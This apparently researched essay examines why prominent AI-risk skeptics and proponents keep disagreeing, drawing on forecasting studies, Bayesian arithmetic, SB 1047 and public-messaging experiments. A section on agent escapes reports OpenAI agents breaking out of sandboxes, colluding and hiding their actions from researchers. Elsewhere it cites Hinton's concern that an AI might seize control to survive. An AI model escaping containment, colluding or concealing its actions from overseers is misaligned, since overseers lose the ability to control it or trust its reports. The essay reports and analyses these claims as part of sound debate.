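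*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts' advantage disappeared when all 38 questions were counted, with experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. The experts had been too optimistic about climate technology. For example, they expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' views on existential risk, so the scores don't show whose view of extinction deserves more trust.

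In the later collaboration, the skeptics gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, compared with the proponents' 10 percent. AI appears to have done this in 2026. The skeptics said such a result would hardly change their estimate of the risk, and the proponents said it would make them slightly less worried.

The institute has since begun a panel that repeatedly asks experts about AI progress. This can show when people change their minds, but not whether an opponent's argument was the reason. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the experts gave it 9 percent.

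### How far the results apply to LeCun, Ng and Mitchell

Most of the skeptics in the collaboration were not machine learning researchers. Some said that technical questions were outside their expertise, whereas LeCun bases his confidence on a design he has worked on for years. Many also regarded their own low estimates as worryingly high. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote, while LeCun says he is not worried at all. But the skeptics' doubts about long chains of reasoning resemble Ng's, and Marcus also argues that it is hard to kill everyone.

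With only 11 people on each side, one or two different recruits could have changed the medians and the ranking of the cruxes. The study also relied on discussion rather than new experiments. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers academic collaborations between opponents, who often run studies together. About 34 percent of the scholars reported that somebody had updated their beliefs, 24 percent reported no updating, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

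A more basic problem is that people may not know what would change their minds. The researchers asked proponents twice how their estimates would change if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median proponent would have raised their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe to 37 percent. After about an hour, the median answer was 17 percent, which was lower than their original estimate. Proponents had also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them cited policy as their reason for lowering theirs.

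## Explanations for the lasting disagreement, tested against later events

The usual explanations for the skepticism of LeCun, Ng and Mitchell fall into five groups. Each implies something that later events can test.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Ignorance: skeptics do not know the arguments | They misstate the arguments, and become more worried once they learn them |
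| Interest: an employer or business shapes their view | Their view changes when their job does |
| Technical beliefs: they disagree about how AI works and will develop | Their view changes when AI develops in ways they did not expect |
| Standard of evidence: they want to see a danger before they act on it | They stay calm about a plausible danger until somebody demonstrates it |
| Commitment: public statements and hostility make changing sides costly | They find new reasons for the same conclusion when old ones fail |

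The last three could explain proponents' views equally well. It is also possible that the skeptics are unpersuaded because the argument is weak.

### How well the skeptics know the argument

LeCun restated instrumental convergence in 2019 before rejecting it, so ignorance of the argument does not explain his view. Bengio recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that when he read a preprint of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he understood the argument intellectually but still thought that AI research was on a good course and that the danger was in the distant future. Field's survey found only a weak link between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and worrying about catastrophe.

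Ignorance of the arguments may explain more of the disagreement among other skeptics. Ng's Senate statement left out the argument that a capable system would resist being switched off. Jordan told Cerf in late September 2026 that Hinton believes scientists have figured out how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, and can combine what many copies learn until superintelligence results. Jordan found none of these steps credible.

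Jordan was right about the copies but not about the brain. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (May 2023), Hinton said that for about 50 years he had expected to improve AI by making it more like the brain, but had changed his mind. Jordan's objection also concerns whether superintelligence will arrive, not whether people could control it.

### LeCun's departure from Meta

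In June 2023, while LeCun worked for Meta, he called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). He said AI would still run in a data center with an off switch. On November 19, 2025, he announced that he was leaving Meta after 12 years, according to Channels TV (2025).

LeCun's view should have softened after he left Meta if the company's interests had produced it, but it did not. *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* (Alcolea, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who blocks an AI because they think it is dangerous is living in medieval obscurantism. In an interview published in October 2026, he told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents involving AI agents.

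LeCun had also disagreed with Meta openly while he worked there. Storyboard18 reports that the company committed more heavily to LLMs while he argued that they would never be truly intelligent. A reorganization gave him a new boss, and layoffs in October 2025 fell disproportionately on the research lab he had built. If he had chosen his opinions to please Meta, he would probably have taken a different view of LLMs.

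The test is imperfect because Meta planned to become a partner of LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). The company also gave him a new financial interest. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that AMI Labs raised its first $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. In an article published by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, LeCun said that his systems would be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than LLMs.

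LeCun's commercial interest could lead him either to stress the dangers of AI or to play them down. A company that sells safer AI gains when customers fear the AI they already have, so he had a reason to emphasize the Hugging Face hack, but he played it down. Fear of advanced AI in general, however, could lead to rules that restrict AMI Labs too. The most profitable message for him is probably that LLMs are limited and unsafe but a better design will be safe, which is roughly what he says. He was saying this by 2023, more than two years before he founded the company, so he probably founded it because of this belief.

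The business may still affect what he emphasizes. In a 2025 talk partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design, and contrasted them with LLMs, which depend on fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model). In Seoul on October 12, 2026, while arguing against a slowdown in AI development, he said that fine-tuning can stop LLMs from giving dangerous answers, according to iNews24. Both statements can be true, since fine-tuning could block most dangerous answers and still fail against a determined user. But he criticized the method when promoting his own design and relied on it when opposing a slowdown.

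LeCun told Axios that people should not listen to the heads of AI companies, because they profit from making their products sound powerful, but he is the executive chairman of a competitor. In June 2026 he warned that leading AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised prices. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was selling an alternative to their products.

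Other skeptics have no such company. Jordan works full-time at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, and Mitchell works at the Santa Fe Institute. Observers also suspect the proponents' motives. When Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of extinction in September 2026, many people thought it was either a blunder or calculated marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

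Hinton thinks employers affect what people say in public. He told PBS that someone who takes a company's money ought to consider its interests when talking to the media. Yet when the interviewer asked what he could now say that he couldn't have said a few months earlier at Google, he answered, "Not much, really."

### Two readings of the agent escapes

LeCun told Forlini that the OpenAI agents had done what people asked, and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments where companies test AI. Jordan also blamed bad engineering. He said OpenAI had let the agents do whatever they wanted and had encouraged them. He added that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

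Hinton described the agents' motives in much the same way. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying in an interview that AI systems' main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". LeCun finds this reassuring because it means the agents were obedient, while Hinton finds it alarming because it means they cared about nothing else. Hinton said that the agents, told to exploit a software flaw, had worked out how to collaborate and had conspired to hide what they did from the researchers. If he is right, LeCun's account is incomplete, because nobody had asked the agents to hide anything, and hiding is a typical example of the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts.

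Both sides can become more confident after the same event without reasoning badly. Suppose that there are three possibilities: AI agents are inherently hard to control, the company was careless, or neither. An escape has a 90 percent chance of happening in each of the first two cases and a 10 percent chance in the third. Bayes' rule then gives these results for an imaginary skeptic and proponent:

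| | Skeptic before | Skeptic after | Proponent before | Proponent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently hard to control | 1% | 2% | 50% | 64% |
| Careless company | 50% | 89% | 25% | 32% |
| Neither | 49% | 10% | 25% | 4% |

The skeptic is now nearly sure the company was careless, and the proponent is more worried about control. Both can say the escape supported what they already thought.

An escape from a repaired sandbox would be more informative. Ma reported that in late September 2026 OpenAI disclosed further hacks, including some that happened after it had added safeguards in response to the Hugging Face attack. If the chance of a repeat is 80 percent when agents are inherently hard to control, 40 percent when the company is careless, and still 10 percent otherwise, the skeptic's estimate rises from 2 percent to about 4 and the proponent's from 64 percent to about 80, which widens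 the gap between them.

LeCun could reply that OpenAI had replaced one bad sandbox with another. According to Forlini, an OpenAI safety researcher shared LeCun's low opinion of AI companies' cybersecurity, but gave it as one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world". Carelessness is a reassuring explanation only if the companies become careful before their systems become much more powerful.

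### What language models changed

Bengio and Hinton both said that progress in language models changed their minds, which supports the explanation that the disagreement rests on technical beliefs. When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language, and GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and trained it for longer or with more computing power or data. He had argued in his own papers that such reasoning needed ingredients these systems lacked, so the improvement counted against his published view.

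Hinton told PBS that he had long used jokes to test whether a machine understood anything, and that a Google chatbot called PaLM had shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. He also compared storage. ChatGPT knew thousands of times more than any person, he said, with about 1 trillion connections to the brain's 100 trillion. Taking "thousands" as only 1,000, each artificial connection would store

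1,000 × 100 = 100,000 times

as much knowledge as a connection in the brain. The figure is very rough. Much of the brain handles sight, movement and memories of a particular life, and none of that counts as knowledge in this comparison. LeCun's comparison of an LLM's training data with what a child sees has a similar weakness, yet he reached the opposite conclusion. He counts the data that a system takes in, while Hinton counts the facts that it can produce.

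LeCun saw the same models improve and kept his view. In May 2026 he told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July he still held that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In Seoul the next month, LeCun narrowed his claim, saying that outside mathematics and software AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge, but he was no more worried about extinction.

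In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians used several programs to check every step.

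Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Kasparov, which did not generalize to much else. He wrote that an exceptional mathematician had guided Claude for months, and that they had relied on a proof checker and a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had already formalized, while biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable.

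Yudkowsky called the same proof a warning sign that people had named decades in advance. He expected the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that AI does especially well where a computer can check the answer, but they disagree about how much important work is like that. Only part of AI research is. A program can measure whether a new model predicts text better than the last one, but it can't easily measure whether the model is trustworthy. LeCun's exception for software covers at least part of this research, because AI systems are software.

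More capable AI does not by itself make researchers worry about extinction. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers expected human-level AI sooner after ChatGPT's release, but their median estimate of the risk did not rise. Bengio became alarmed after ChatGPT's release, when he also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. LeCun expects machines to outsmart people eventually but thinks he knows roughly how to make them controllable. The two men's beliefs about control explain more of their disagreement than their beliefs about LLMs do.

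### When to act on a danger

Bengio illustrates the dispute over evidence with a disagreement between two physicists. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 percent. According to Leo Szilard, Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down this possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio sides with Szilard, arguing that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that people making decisions have to act before they are sure.

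Fermi produced a chain reaction in 1942, so Szilard's caution looks wise in hindsight. But Bengio chose this example, and a skeptic could choose one of the many cases in which a worrying possibility did not come true.

LeCun and Ng ask for the kind of evidence that Fermi's attitude suggests. LeCun wants a design before he discusses the danger, and Ng wants a plausible path. But a difference in standards can't explain most of their disagreement with Bengio. Suppose a precaution removes a risk completely but sacrifices a thousandth of what a catastrophe would destroy. It is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1 percent. Someone who sees a 1 percent risk should take it, but someone who accepts the estimate of below 0.01 percent attributed to LeCun should not, even by Szilard's standard.

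Both sides can also apply their standards unevenly. LeCun asked for a design before he would take the danger seriously, but in 2023 he was already confident that a design nobody had built would be safe. Proponents are often alarmed that no safety method has been proven, even though the lack of a proven route to extinction does not reassure them. This makes sense if mistakes would be irreversible, but it means almost any uncertainty counts in favor of their policy.

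### The cost of changing sides

Bengio describes changing his mind about AI risk as painful. He had built his identity around doing useful work, and then had to consider that this work might be very destructive. He writes that people naturally brush such thoughts aside or look for comforting arguments. The same tendency could affect LeCun, whose career is as closely tied to deep learning, but it did not stop Bengio or Hinton from changing their minds.

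Bengio had less to retract than LeCun. He had not campaigned against the idea of existential risk before 2023, and in 2019 he was moderating other people's arguments, whereas LeCun had published an article against the idea and spent years defending his position. Since then Bengio has built a public career on warning about the danger, and LawZero exists to develop his answer to it, so he would now find it much harder to change his mind again. He admits that biases probably still affect him, and asks people with strong positions on either side to examine their own certainty.

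LeCun's language, at least, has grown more hostile. He told Forlini that the effective altruism movement was "super toxic" and that its followers in AI companies suffered from "paranoia". Some staff at these companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counseling or taken time off because they fear their work could cause serious harm. Distress can distort judgment, but it is also a normal response to believing that many people may die, so it does not show that the belief is false.

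Commitment to a view is hard to test as an explanation, because people who are right also keep the same view for years. A better sign of commitment is that someone's reasons change but their conclusion doesn't. LeCun dropped his 2019 objection that nobody had a design for intelligent machines, but he did not become more worried. This is weaker evidence of commitment than it seems, because he thinks his own design would keep such machines safe.

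Proponents have changed their reasons too. In September 2026 Hinton partly agreed with Mitchell's 2019 reply to Russell's climate example. He said a moderately intelligent AI might get rid of people to reduce carbon dioxide, but a "really smart" one would realize nobody had intended this. He remained worried because the AI might still take control to survive or get things done. He may simply have replaced a worse argument with a better one, and LeCun deserves the same benefit of the doubt.

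### What would change their minds

LeCun has named a condition for discussing how to control superhuman AI, but not for fearing it. In May 2024, he wrote that before "urgently figuring out" how to control such systems, researchers needed the beginning of a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* lists the abilities he had in mind: a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some reasoning and the ability to plan.

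In March 2026 Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, announced that it was building systems that "understand the world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan" (The Express Tribune, *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion*, 2026). LeCun told EDB that the company already had prototypes with some common sense. The prototypes may not be smarter than a cat, but they sound like the beginning of a hint of a design for a system that is. By his own condition, then, the question of control is no longer premature. He could reply that AMI Labs is already working on it, since the same announcement promises systems that are "controllable and safe".

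Ng asked for a plausible path to extinction and named an early warning sign of AI-designed weapons, but he has not named an event that would make him fear an AI system acting on its own. Constantin reported that Ng was still calling the extinction warnings science fiction in September 2026, after the escapes by AI agents.

The proponents are not much more specific. Bengio would "really like to be convinced" that there is no need to worry. A reliable way to control AI agents would presumably convince him, but he has not said how anyone could show that a method is reliable enough. Hinton said that people might be safer if a more intelligent AI's main concern was their well-being, but he did not say how they could tell whether it was.

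Yudkowsky's warning sign has a related problem. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a proponent puts the risk at 20 percent, gives AI a 10 percent chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis that year, and would move to 30 percent if it did. To be consistent, the proponent must fall to

(0.20 − 0.10 × 0.30) / 0.90 ≈ 18.9 percent

after a year without a proof. Anyone alarmed by the proof should therefore have become slightly less worried in each earlier year that AI failed to find one.

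### Whether the argument is weak

The skeptics may be unpersuaded because the argument is not good enough, and several facts fit that explanation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, weeks of paid argument barely moved the skeptics' median estimate of the risk, although most of them did not work in AI and had no public position to defend. Turner, who proved the theorem most often cited for instrumental convergence, later rejected many of the arguments for existential risk. Bengio understood Russell's argument for years without being alarmed, until a chatbot alarmed him.

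Bengio's delay is also consistent with the argument being sound but conditional. The argument is about what will happen if people build extremely capable planners that they can't align, so someone can accept all of it and see no urgency until such planners seem near.

The argument is weakest on probability, because it gives reasons why people might lose control but no way to calculate how likely that is. Bengio compares the dispute to machine learning models that fit the same data but make very different predictions where there is no data. For example, the formulas *y* = *x* and *y* = *x*² both pass through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), but at *x* = 10 the first gives 10 and the second 100. Nobody has data on machines more intelligent than people, so one well-informed researcher could reasonably put the risk at 1 percent and another at 20 percent.

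The lack of data is also a problem for confident skeptics. An estimate of one in 10 million requires positive reasons to think that people will stay in control, and a weak argument for danger does not provide them. Bengio writes that being certain of doom and ridiculing other people's views as science fiction are both incompatible with an open mind.

The best explanation for LeCun's disagreement is therefore that the argument leaves room for doubt, and he doubts it mainly because he believes engineers can build obedient machines. Commitment to his position may make him more certain than the evidence warrants, while ignorance and his former job at Meta explain little. The same combination of room for doubt, technical belief and commitment can explain a proponent's confidence that engineers will fail. Ng's and Mitchell's doubts have more to do with how distant human-level AI seems to them,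 so progress in AI is more likely to change their minds than LeCun's.

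## Whether to address the skeptics or the researchers who listen to them

Bengio and Russell have argued with LeCun for years without persuading him. Proponents could keep trying to persuade LeCun, Ng and Mitchell, or they could address the many researchers who hear both sides. They could also set extinction aside and work with the skeptics on dangers that both camps accept. The skeptics face the same choice, since they have not persuaded Hinton or Bengio. LeCun chose the wider audience in October 2023, when he urged experts who doubted the extinction threat to speak up.

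### The case for each approach

The main reason to engage the famous skeptics is their influence. Millions of people have enrolled in Ng's online courses, US senators have asked for his advice, and journalists regularly ask LeCun to comment on alarming news about AI.

A skeptic who changed sides would also tell listeners something new. People expect Bengio to warn about AI, so another warning from him barely affects a well-informed listener. Suppose a lifelong skeptic has a 10 percent chance of publicly changing sides if the danger is real and a 1 percent chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a listener who thought the danger was 5 percent likely to be real should raise that to about 34 percent after hearing the news.

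Real conversions seem to have had less effect. Hinton and Bengio publicly warned of the risk in the spring of 2023, yet the median risk estimate in that October's AI Impacts survey was the same as the year before. The comparison is rough because people tend to answer with round numbers and much else happened between the two surveys. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the rest of the field would follow LeCun if he changed his mind.

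Arguing with skeptics can be useful even when they don't change their minds. Mitchell found that a person had prompted GPT-4 toward hiring its human worker, and Hinton now agrees with part of her reply to the climate machine story. Proponents who spoke only to sympathetic audiences would be slower to find such mistakes.

The case for addressing other researchers is that more of them seem open to persuasion. On average, the academics in Field's survey were close to neutral about whether catastrophic risks are overstated. That average could result from firm opinions on both sides, but many of the researchers Gates interviewed said they had changed their minds about something. Field's reading test was too small to show whether a short text would change their minds.

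*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that newcomers and experts responded very differently to a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction, then discussed objections with a moderator for about 35 minutes. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate of the risk afterward and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

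With only ten experts, the true share who would move up could be as high as 26 percent, since even then there would be about a 5 percent chance (0.74^10) that none of the ten did. The event had no comparison group, Soares co-wrote the paper, and most of the audience was worried before he spoke. Only eight of the 89 people who answered both surveys were faculty or academic researchers, in any field. The result supports talking to newcomers, but it provides little evidence about machine learning researchers.

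Working on shared concerns would start with wider support. Few university or company researchers named existential risk as a concern in the 2024 survey, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Far more were worried about how people use AI after its release. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a test of messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest.

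A coalition against misuse may do nothing about AI systems that act against everyone's wishes. Skeptics might also suspect proponents of using the shared concern about misuse to bring in policies meant for such systems. A standard for containing AI agents during tests would avoid much of this difficulty because it would help with both kinds of risk.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 shows how far famous researchers can influence legislation. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued them if they broke the rules and their model helped cause a disaster, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

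Ng argued that legislators should regulate harmful applications of AI and leave the general technology alone. LeCun warned that making developers liable for what other people do with their models would stop development. Both feared the bill would harm open models. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote in support of the bill and called it the minimum needed for effective regulation. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

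One of Newsom's reasons was that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which resembles Ng's argument. Another was that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. This objection implies that the bill was too narrow, but neither LeCun nor Ng wanted a broader one. Earlier in September, Newsom had also said he worried about a chilling effect on open-source development, a concern LeCun and Ng shared.

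But Google, Meta, OpenAI, venture capitalists and several members of Congress had also lobbied against the bill, often with the same arguments. Fei-Fei Li, who had published an article against the bill, is the researcher most visibly linked to the veto. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li in opposing it, and on the day of the veto Newsom named Li as one of the experts who would help California design better rules. This shows only that he respected her judgment. Nobody can tell from the public record whether he would have signed the bill if LeCun and Ng had kept quiet.

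The episode also weakens the case for concentrating on one or two skeptics, because a politician who wants expert support for a veto needs only one eminent name. Suppose there are five such skeptics, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of changing sides. The chance that all five do is

0.1^5 = 1 in 100,000.

The same applies to politicians who want to pass a law. Newsom, for example, could have cited Hinton or Bengio if he had decided to sign.

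### Whether established scientists resist new ideas

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced. If he was right, proponents of the arguments for AI existential risk should ignore LeCun and talk to students. Two studies of other sciences only partly support his claim.

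In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond traced the opinions of 67 British scientists in the ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. By 1869, about three quarters of them had come to accept that species evolve. The holdouts were older on average, but age explained less than 10 percent of the variation in acceptance.

Hull and his colleagues counted scientists as accepting evolution even if they rejected natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how evolution works, as many did. Similarly, LeCun accepts that machines will one day match humans in every domain but rejects the conclusion that proponents of existential risk arguments draw from it.

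A 2019 study by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin is closer to Planck's claim. They identified 452 star life scientists who had died while still active, and compared their specialties with similar ones whose stars had lived. After a star's death, papers by the star's collaborators fell by about 20 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by about 8 percent. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many came from people new to the specialty. They found little sign that the stars had used control of grants or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active.

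That supports the idea that famous researchers affect what other people are willing to work on. But Azoulay and his colleagues counted papers and didn't measure beliefs, and a newcomer can write a good paper on a different problem without thinking the famous researcher was wrong.

AI risk has eminent scientists on both sides, so it is unclear which of them newcomers would defer to. Age doesn't predict who changed sides. Hinton was 75 when he left Google to warn about AI. Bengio, who also changed sides, was 59 at the time, and Ng, who wasn't persuaded, was 47.

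A more serious problem with the comparison is that we now know species evolve, which makes the holdouts of 1869 look stubborn. If Hull had studied the reception of an idea that later failed, the same resistance would look like good judgment. Darwin's critics could also examine fossils and living species, whereas AI researchers are arguing about machines that don't exist yet.

### How expert opinion affects other people

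Some campaigners want to publicize how many experts are worried. *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track* urges these experts to sign a statement in favor of banning superintelligence. The signatures are meant mainly for the general public, on the grounds that most people would be astonished to learn how many experts share this worry.

AI Impacts tested a similar message in a series of informal polls, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans estimated the risk that AI would cause extinction or something comparable, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the average rose by 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion did worst, raising estimates less than a control argument that predicted only that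 AI would contribute to music production.

One reader suggested an explanation. The argument told people that experts put the risk at around 5 percent, but participants had started with an average of 24 percent and a median of 11. Someone who starts at 24 percent and gives the experts' figure a weight of one tenth will move to

0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 5 = 22.1 percent.

On this account, the experts' figure makes people more worried only if their own estimate starts out lower. LeCun and Ng would be among them, and perhaps many of their followers. But only about 45 people read each argument, so the ranking of the arguments is unreliable.

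An earlier round of the same polls comes closer to testing the effect of disagreement, because counterarguments appeared below each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. In later rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. If this holds up, a debate between Bengio and LeCun may leave an audience less worried than a talk by Bengio alone, as may have happened in Toronto. Hearing both sides could still improve the audience's judgment, even if it sets back the proponents' campaign.

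Polls about a pause in AI development give a weaker hint that the number of experts mentioned affects public support. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reported 51 percent support and 25 percent opposition among people told that "some" technology leaders had signed the pause letter. YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent support, and one version of its question mentioned more than 1,000 signatories. The two polls also differed in other ways, so the number may have had no effect.

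Researchers have studied such messages much more thoroughly for climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment with 10,527 people, some of whom read that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing it. The message corrected their beliefs about the scientists by a substantial 0.47 standard deviations but increased their worry by only 0.05. The average person who read it was therefore more worried than about 52 percent of those who hadn't, compared with 50 percent if it had no effect. The message did not directly increase support for public action.

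In an American survey experiment published in 2014, the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy. If public opinion on AI risk responds the same way, a few prominent skeptics could offset a much larger number of worried researchers, and changing one skeptic's mind would not remove the others' dissent.

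Results from climate science may not carry over, because AI researchers have no comparable consensus to report. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans also think less well of AI scientists than of climate scientists, so they may give less weight to what AI scientists say. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* tested messages about AI in two experiments, but those messages described agreement among scientists about AI that benefits society. The messages increased support for AI research indirectly, partly by making people more hopeful. A skeptic could use the same method to reassure the public.

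Yudkowsky and Soares try to use the disagreement itself as an argument. On their book's website, in *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, they write that such deep division suggests a field at an early stage, like alchemy, rather than a mature science. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists would nearly all have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic. A reader could just as reasonably conclude from the field's immaturity that it is too early to act.

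Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public. A machine learning researcher can check some of an expert's reasoning, so they have less need to rely on the expert's reputation.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter of July 28, gives some idea of what less famous people at the leading AI companies think. The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They wanted help developing tools to slow this work deliberately, but did not call for a slowdown now or mention extinction.

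The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, but most signatories were not well known outside their companies. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for".

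In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz reproduces a count of the signatures on the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Employees chose whether to sign, so the share who signed isn't an estimate of how many agree. The other 96 percent include people who disagreed, people who never saw the letter, and people who avoid signing things. Many employees are not researchers. People who worry about AI are more likely to apply to Anthropic, which may explain its higher share. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signing it involved little risk for their staff and may have pleased their managers. By contrast, when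 more than 100 employees of leading AI companies publicly supported SB 1047 in September 2024, some were contradicting their employers.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the result to any argument. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack only a week before the letter appeared. Altman said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some signatories had worried about AI for years, but others may have responded mainly to the news.

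The letter does show that a request based on common ground can attract people with different beliefs. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thought people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Mowshowitz considered the vague wording deliberate and wise because it allowed more people to sign. Soares complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to today's break-ins or to machines replacing humanity. Proponents who choose common ground must accept some ambiguity and cannot later treat every signature as support for their view of extinction.

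### An invented comparison

A simple calculation helps to compare the two audiences. All its inputs are invented. Suppose that a proponent can spend a year either on one famous skeptic or on 500 younger researchers. The skeptic has a 1 percent chance of changing sides, and 100,000 researchers and students would take notice. Each younger researcher has a 5 percent chance and would reach 20 colleagues. Multiplying chance by reach gives

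- 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 people for the famous skeptic
- 500 × 0.05 × 20 = 500 people for the younger researchers

On these estimates, addressing the skeptic is the better choice by two to one if the skeptic has a 1 percent chance of changing sides. The two plans are equal at 0.5 percent, and at 0.1 percent addressing the younger researchers is better by five to one.

The skeptic's chance of changing sides therefore determines the result, and it is also the hardest input to estimate. LeCun, Ng and Mitchell have all kept their views since mid-2023, which is about ten years between them without a change. If we treat those years as independent, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance is about 26 percent a year, by the same arithmetic as for the ten experts at Harvard. The record is therefore compatible with an annual chance of 0.1 percent and with one of 10 percent. The skeptic's reach matters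 just as much in the formula, but researchers could estimate it by surveying people about whose opinions they follow.

The two approaches also differ in risk, which the averages don't show. In the original example, the proponent who addresses the skeptic has a 99 percent chance of achieving nothing by this measure, while the one who addresses younger researchers can expect to persuade about 25 of them.

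A few of those 25 might reach far more than 20 people. Coxon was little known before the resignation post of September 2026. It drew more than 100 million views within days, while a similar 2024 post by Jan Leike, a much better-known researcher who was leaving OpenAI, drew 6.1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since the public had turned against data centers by 2026. He also notes that a belief, true or false, can spread simply because people keep seeing it. Nobody could have picked Coxon out in advance, and the view count doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

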